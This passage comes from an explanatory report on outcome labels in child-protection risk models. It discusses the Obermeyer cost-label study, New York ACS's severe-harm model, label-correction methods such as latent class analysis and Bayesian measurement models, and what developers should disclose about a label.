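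Hospital records are incomplete, especially for neglect, and a family's willingness to seek care could affect them. Access to the score did not significantly change how often children went to hospital overall, so a change in families' willingness to seek care is a less likely explanation for the result. Because assignment was random, the result also cannot be explained by differences in poverty or hospital use between high-scoring and low-scoring families, although such differences could explain the results of the Allegheny validation studies.

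### Ranking the studies by their dependence on the proxy

The table lists the studies by how much their main conclusions depend on agency records as a measure of harm, from least to most.

| Study | Stand-in for harm | Findings that survive if the stand-in is poor |
|---|---|---|
| *Better Together* | Hospital encounters | The effect on harm, as far as hospitals record it |
| Cheng and colleagues | None for the racial gaps; the tool's target outcomes for accuracy | The size of the gaps, but not whether they are justified |
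| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Removal or substantiation | The narrower gaps, but not the gain in welfare |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Case opening or a further report | The screening rates, but not the changes in accuracy |
| Baron and others | A new investigation | The raw gap in placement, but not the unwarranted part |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Removal within two years | How well the model predicts removals in each group |

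The 2018 audit comes last because it tested the model against the same outcome the model was trained to predict. If the county removed Black children from their homes more readily than white children in the same danger, that bias would raise both Black children's risk scores and their recorded removals, and a model that had learned the bias perfectly would pass the calibration test.

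## Ways to choose or correct the outcome

Developers can deal with a poor label when they choose what to predict, or try to correct for its errors afterwards.

### Choosing a different label

The best-known example of a harmful label comes from US health care. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with patients' illnesses at a large academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had about 26% more chronic conditions.

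The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed little wrong. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

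They then trained new models on three labels: total cost, avoidable cost (such as emergency visits) and the number of active chronic conditions. A developer could have defended any of the three, but Black patients' share of the highest-risk group was nearly twice as high when the label was chronic conditions (26.7%) as when it was total cost (14.1%).

The hospital could build a better label from diagnoses and laboratory results, but a child protection agency has nothing similar for children nobody has examined. In New Zealand's newborn models, switching labels barely changed the share of selected children with a later finding, perhaps because most of the labels came from one agency's files. A new label is more likely to help if it comes from a different source, but sources such as hospital injury records cover only some kinds of harm.

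Developers can also match the label to the decision. *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019) advises agencies to start with the service they want to allocate and then find an outcome that reflects the risks it is meant to reduce. New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) now has separate models for separate decisions, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), an annual disclosure required by city law. One model helps allocate 100 housing vouchers by predicting which families will apply and qualify for a homeless shelter within 12 months. That label is close to the need for housing, although it misses families who crowd in with relatives instead. Another model predicts an indicated investigation within 24 months and is used to decide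 which families in prevention services should have an ACS specialist at a planning meeting. This label has all the problems of substantiation.

### Limiting the label to severe harm

ACS conducts about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 while they are still open. Since May 2018, a model has ranked investigations for this review. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of having "substantiated allegations of physical or sex abuse" in the next 24 months. The highest score among the children becomes the investigation's score. Reviewers look for gaps in required practice or documentation and raise them with the field office. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores.

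Weiner and Chor describe an early version built with about 200 predictors on about 200,000 children whose investigations ended in 2013 or 2014. Of these children, 5.7% had the outcome within two years. Researchers reported on what appears to be the same model, a random forest, in a north-eastern city they did not name. The model's AUC was 80% for severe harm within one or two years and 75% within six months. Their models for predicting a further indicated investigation or a child's death had AUCs of 68% to 72%. The severe-harm model even predicted deaths better than the model trained on deaths, probably because there were too few deaths to learn from.

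A narrow label has an advantage over "any finding", which gives educational neglect of a truant teenager the same weight as physical abuse of a toddler. The higher AUC is a weaker argument for the narrow label, because findings that were easier to predict from New York's files could still be a poor measure of harm. In the New Zealand benefit data, by contrast, findings of physical or sexual abuse were the hardest to predict.

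The name "severe harm" is also misleading, because the published definition has no test of how badly a child was hurt. A substantiated allegation over a minor bruise would count, but a baby who nearly starved would not unless there was also a finding of physical or sexual abuse. The 5.7% amounts to more than 11,000 children. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes the tool as scoring the chance that a child will be "severely injured". Unless ACS applies a stricter test that it has not published, that description is too narrow. The label also still depends on what an investigator can prove.

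Most flags are wrong even by this label. At one threshold that Weiner and Chor present, the model flags about 15% of children, including half of those who go on to have the outcome and 12% of the others. With a base rate of 5.7%, about one flagged child in five would have a later finding. In an internal audit that The Markup obtained, ACS acknowledged that such predictions "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". ACS also found that the model identified past cases of harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child under one or a caregiver who misused drugs or alcohol.

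ACS told The Markup that it had not studied how the extra review affects cases and that an experiment would not be feasible. The second claim is hard to accept, because the unit can review only about 6% of investigations. ACS could randomly choose which cases just above and below the cut-off get the review, then compare what happened to the children.

ACS retrained the model in 2025, partly because changes in policy and practice had made the old data less representative. According to the previous year's disclosure, New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), ACS had trained the old version on investigations from April 2014 to April 2016 and tested it on those from the following year. (The Markup gives the training years as 2013 and 2014.) ACS trained and tested the new version on investigations from the same period, 2012 to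 2022. This data set is much larger, but the test no longer shows how well the model performs when policy changes after the training period.

The new data also include more than four years in which ACS was already using the tool to choose cases for review. If a review led investigators to substantiate abuse they would otherwise have missed, the old scores helped create the new labels. The model now also scores families on a separate assessment track called CARES, although ACS trained the model only on closed investigations. If CARES ends without a finding, as assessment tracks usually do, its growth will also make the label rarer without making children safer.

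### Combining several outcomes

After testing single labels, Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on an index that combined predictions of health and cost. It reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%. A composite label like this can make up for gaps in any one record.

The effect of combining records depends on the rule used. Suppose 100 of 1,000 children suffer harm, and each of two kinds of record independently captures 40% of the harmed children and 5% of the others.

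| Label is 1 if the child has | Harmed children labelled 1 | Unharmed children labelled 1 | Share of labels of 1 that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first record | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Either record | 64 | 88 | 42% |
| Both records | 16 | 2 | 88% |

An "either" rule, which the Danish Decision Support label used, misses fewer harmed children but adds more false positives. A "both" rule produces far fewer false positives, but it misses 84 of the 100 harmed children.

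Real records are rarely independent of one another. For example, a substantiated finding and a removal often come from the same investigation, so a label that requires both may mostly count the same decision twice.

Latent class analysis, a method from psychology and political science, estimates the accuracy of several records at once without knowing the truth about any child. With three records, the share of children who have all three is

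p × d₁ × d₂ × d₃ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃,

where p is the share of harmed children, and each d and f is the chance that a record exists for a harmed or an unharmed child. Similar equations cover the other combinations of records. They provide seven independent frequencies, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns.

Latent class analysis assumes that among harmed children, having one record does not make another more likely, and that the same is true among unharmed children. This assumption fails when some families are watched more closely than others. For example, 1,000 children might all be unharmed, while teachers, police and doctors each report 40% of the 500 whose families they watch closely and 5% of the other 500. If the reports are independent within each half, the method would divide the children into two equal groups, with reporting rates of 40% and 5%. An analyst expecting to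 find harm would call the first group maltreated, although its families had only been watched more closely.

The Hui–Walter method, developed for medical tests, can work with only two records if there are two populations with different rates of harm. It also requires each record to be equally accurate in both populations. That assumption is disputed when the populations are Black and white families, or families with and without a social worker.

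Another kind of composite uses staff decisions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed using the staff decision as the label in cases where staff would nearly always agree, and the recorded outcome in all other cases. This could correct the label of a serious case that staff always investigate and successfully resolve, which would otherwise be 0. The method assumes that staff are right when they agree, so the labels would reproduce a prejudice that most of them share.

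### Modelling the error

Every risk model contains an assumption about how its label relates to the target, even if its developers never write it down. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues recommend making this explicit by separating two steps. The first is a measurement model, which estimates the target from everything on file:

estimated target = M(X, D, Y),

where X is the case information, D the past decision and Y the recorded outcome. The second is the prediction model, which learns to predict that estimate from the information available when staff use the tool. A test on held-back cases can assess the second step. It cannot assess the first, because the held-back cases have no record of the true outcome either.

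The table gives the main assumption behind several measurement models.

| Measurement model | Assumption that the agency's records cannot confirm |
|---|---|
| Use the label unchanged | The label and the target are equivalent |
| Correct for missed and false cases | Error rates depend only on whether the child suffered harm |
| Estimate the outcome without intervention | No unrecorded factor affected both the decision and the outcome |
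| Use staff decisions where staff agree | Decisions on which staff agree are correct |
| Latent class analysis | Records are independent among harmed children and among unharmed children |

The first row looks like the cautious option because it involves no extra modelling, but its assumption is the strongest in the table.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) offer a more flexible approach in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which is a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, and updates it with the data. The researchers treat the true outcome as one of the unknowns and specify how it produces the label.

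They tested this on diabetes, using a US health survey that measured blood sugar as well as asking people whether they had a diagnosis. Research had estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. A model trained on diagnoses would therefore underestimate the risk for everyone, and most of all for uninsured people. In the researchers' model, each person has an unobserved severity, u, which depends on facts such as age and weight:

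the person has diabetes if u ≥ 0

the person has a diagnosis if u ≥ t + e.

The threshold t is 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people, whose symptoms must be worse before a doctor diagnoses them. The small positive term e allows for personal differences, such as how readily someone visits a doctor. The predictions were well calibrated for both groups and about as good as those of a model trained on the blood tests. Overall accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, so the main benefit was better calibration.

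The researchers calculated the two thresholds from published estimates of undiagnosed diabetes, not from the diagnoses themselves. Those estimates came from testing people who had no diagnosis. A similar model for child protection would need estimates of how much maltreatment goes unrecorded among families with frequent and infrequent contact with services, but there is no equivalent of the blood test for diabetes. It would also have to allow for mistaken findings of maltreatment, whereas the diabetes model assumes no false diagnoses.

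A second example from Mikhaeil and colleagues shows why collecting more records cannot fill this gap. It concerns crime and arrests, but the same equations could describe harm and reports. If X is a family's contact with services, u is harm and y is the recorded outcome, then, leaving out random variation,

u = βX and y = αX + γu, so y = (α + βγ)X.

Here β is the link between contact and danger, α is the extra recording that contact produces by itself, and γ is the effect of harm on the record. The data determine only the sum α + βγ. If that sum is 0.5, contact might have no link with danger (α = 0.5, β = 0), or it might be strongly linked to danger and have little effect of its own on recording (α = 0.1, β = 1, γ = 0.4). Both possibilities fit the data equally well, however many case files there are.

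In a simulation, the Bayesian model outperformed the ordinary regressions, but the researchers had given it priors centred on the true values of β and γ. Its predictions got worse when they supplied wrong values, and an error in β reintroduced systematic differences between neighbourhoods. They doubt that anyone knows enough to use the method for crime. The same objection applies to child protection, though a developer using the model would at least have to state and defend a value for β.

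If detection differs by race, a correction may need race as an input. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that this could conflict with legal rules against treating people differently because of their race.

### Leaving out predictors that track detection

A developer who cannot estimate β can instead remove variables that seem to reflect how closely a family is observed more than how much danger a child is in. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that removing such a variable can make a model better at predicting the true outcome, even as it becomes worse at predicting the label. Removing variables requires less outside knowledge than building a full measurement model, because the developer only has to judge the direction of a relationship.

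In the diabetes data, dropping insurance status from the model trained on diagnoses improved its predictions of actual diabetes, but both versions still underestimated the risk. The measurement model did better than either because it used insurance status to correct the label. Leaving out a predictor makes sense mainly when a developer knows that it affects detection but not by how much.

Several variables in New York's model are candidates for removal. The version The Markup investigated had 279 variables, including the number and length of calls about a child and the family's borough and community district. The list of predictors that Weiner and Chor presented in 2019 included race, but the later model did not use it directly. ACS acknowledges in its documents that variables such as geography may act as "partial proxies for race". Jenna Lauter of the New York Civil Liberties Union told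 The Markup that ACS has offices in only some neighbourhoods, which leads to more involvement in those neighbourhoods and skews the data.

Long calls might mean that a caller has detailed and worrying evidence, so call length does not obviously measure how much a family is observed. Using the district where a family lives is harder to defend, unless ACS can show that it adds information about danger that is not already in the file.

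### Reporting a range of results

When nobody can justify a single correction, a developer can show how the results change under different assumptions. One of the two checks Guerdan and colleagues recommend for this is outcome cross-validation, in which the developer trains a model on one label and tests it on several others. Good results on all of them are reassuring if the labels come from different sources. If the labels all come from one agency's files, the model may have learned the errors they share.

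These tests should also show whether the models select the same children. Suppose two models each flag 100 children, and 30 in each group have a later finding. The two groups could share 90 children or only 10. New Zealand's comparison of five labels did not report this overlap.

The other check is a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how large an error would have to be to change a conclusion. If false findings are rare enough to ignore, a family's true risk is roughly its recorded risk divided by the detection rate. For example, Family A has a recorded risk of 6% and Family B has one of 4%. The agency detects 40% of the harm in families like A.

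| Detection in families like B | True risk, Family A | True risk, Family B | Family in more danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 10% | A |
| 30% | 15% | 13% | A |
| 27% | 15% | 15% | Neither |
| 20% | 15% | 20% | B |

The ranking reverses if detection is more than 1.5 times as high in families like A. For Black and white children, the national comparison for 2006 implied a detection ratio of about 1.1, while the comparison that combined California's records with national survey rates implied about 1.8. An agency could use the recorded ranking for these two families if it accepted the first estimate, but would have to reverse it if it accepted the second.

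Some pairs of families will keep the same ranking under every plausible detection rate, and staff can rely more on their scores. Where the ranking changes, reporting a range or stating that the model cannot separate the families would be more honest than giving them two different scores. The analysis takes little work and no new data, but someone has to decide which detection rates are plausible.

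### Areas instead of individuals, or no prediction

The most radical option is to stop scoring families. An agency could instead use its records to decide where to put services, and leave decisions about individual families to staff. A mistaken label would then shift some funding between neighbourhoods rather than mark a particular parent as dangerous.

In *Aligning a Household-Level Service Array Through a Jurisdiction-Wide Child Maltreatment Prevention Effort*, Green, Glass and colleagues (2025) propose a plan that begins by dividing a city or county into a grid of small squares and estimating the risk in each from past substantiated cases, violent crime, census data and features such as liquor stores, transit stops and daycare centres. Households in the highest-risk squares, perhaps the top quarter, could then choose from services such as nurse visits, free college tuition and a basic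 income. To share the services fairly, the local government could group the squares by poverty or race and select the highest-risk ones in each group.

A map of risk would still need correcting for local differences in how readily staff substantiate maltreatment, as New Zealand's office figures suggested. Area targeting also misses many children. If harm is twice as common in the targeted quarter of equally populated map squares as in the rest, 60% of harmed children live outside the target area. Missing them is tolerable for optional services, but a hotline worker would still need a way to decide about calls from outside that area.

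Later in the plan, after several years of services, the researchers would train a model to predict maltreatment in each household and search for the combination of services with the lowest predicted risk. They acknowledge that maltreatment has no universally agreed definition. The candidate outcomes are a report, an investigation, a substantiated finding or a removal, usually within six months to two years, and the researchers would choose among them with the local government. This is more open than the way most developers have chosen a label, and it gives officials a chance to object before anyone builds the model. As of September 2025, the researchers were still looking for a place to try the plan.

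A label can be poor even when it is chosen openly. The protocol labels a household "maltreatment absent" if it received services but does not appear in the state's child welfare records, which treats undetected harm as safety. The search for better services is also weak because it relies on associations. Families in trouble may accept more help, so a model could link a useful service with maltreatment and recommend withdrawing it. In the protocol's made-up example, one option lowers a household's predicted risk from 85% to 50% partly by taking a service away.

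Opponents of individual scoring raise objections that a better label would not resolve. ACS does not tell families or their lawyers when its model flags a case, so parents cannot challenge the score. Jasmine Mitchell, a New York mother, told The Markup about two investigations that ended as unfounded and said, "I'm still in the database". Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*, a critical article about the agency's six algorithms, describes a mother who grew up in foster care and whose son was later taken into it. If a parent's childhood in care raises the score, the parent can do nothing about that increase.

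California spent three years testing a tool for prioritizing hotline calls, then abandoned it. According to The Markup, a state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias. Los Angeles County began its own pilot in 2021, found no increase in racial bias, and decided in 2024 to keep the tool it had tested.

Supporters reply that staff without a score use the same records. A hotline worker who sees five earlier reports will probably worry more than one who sees none, even if the reports came from a hostile neighbour. The think tank FREOPP (2026) argues that people reviewing a child's death or serious injury too often find earlier referrals, emergency visits and screened-out reports that seemed minor on their own. On this view, refusing to use a model leaves the bias in place and makes the warning signs easier to miss.

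The first part of the reply is sound, since removing a model does not correct the files. The argument from reviews is weaker, because reviews start with children who came to serious harm. A model would also flag the many families who have the same scattered entries but whose children were not seriously harmed. Workers can also use information that a training label does not capture. The Colorado caseworkers studied by Eiermann and colleagues discounted some scores for this reason, though they did not object to algorithms in principle. For example, a worker who hears about a dispute can discount five reports from a hostile neighbour, whereas a model trained to predict the sixth report would use them as evidence.

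### What developers should disclose about a label

New York's annual disclosure gives the event, the time window and the number of training cases for the severe-harm model. It omits the base rate, the error rates and the list of predictors. For two other ACS models, it specifies that no family appears in both the training and test data, but it gives no such assurance for this one. A parent, a judge or an outside researcher would need more than that to assess a label. Developers should publish:

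- the exact event and time window, who decides that the event has happened, and how they code cases that nobody investigated;
- the decision that the score will inform, and whether it estimates what will happen with or without intervention;
- the share of cases with the label, and any difference between the families in the training data and those the agency will score;
- the other labels they tried, and how many of the same children each would have selected;
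- the detection rates they assumed, and how far those could change before the ranking of families did;
- the results of any check against records from outside the agency, including results that did not favour the model;
- each change to the label or training data, and whether earlier scores could have influenced the new outcomes.
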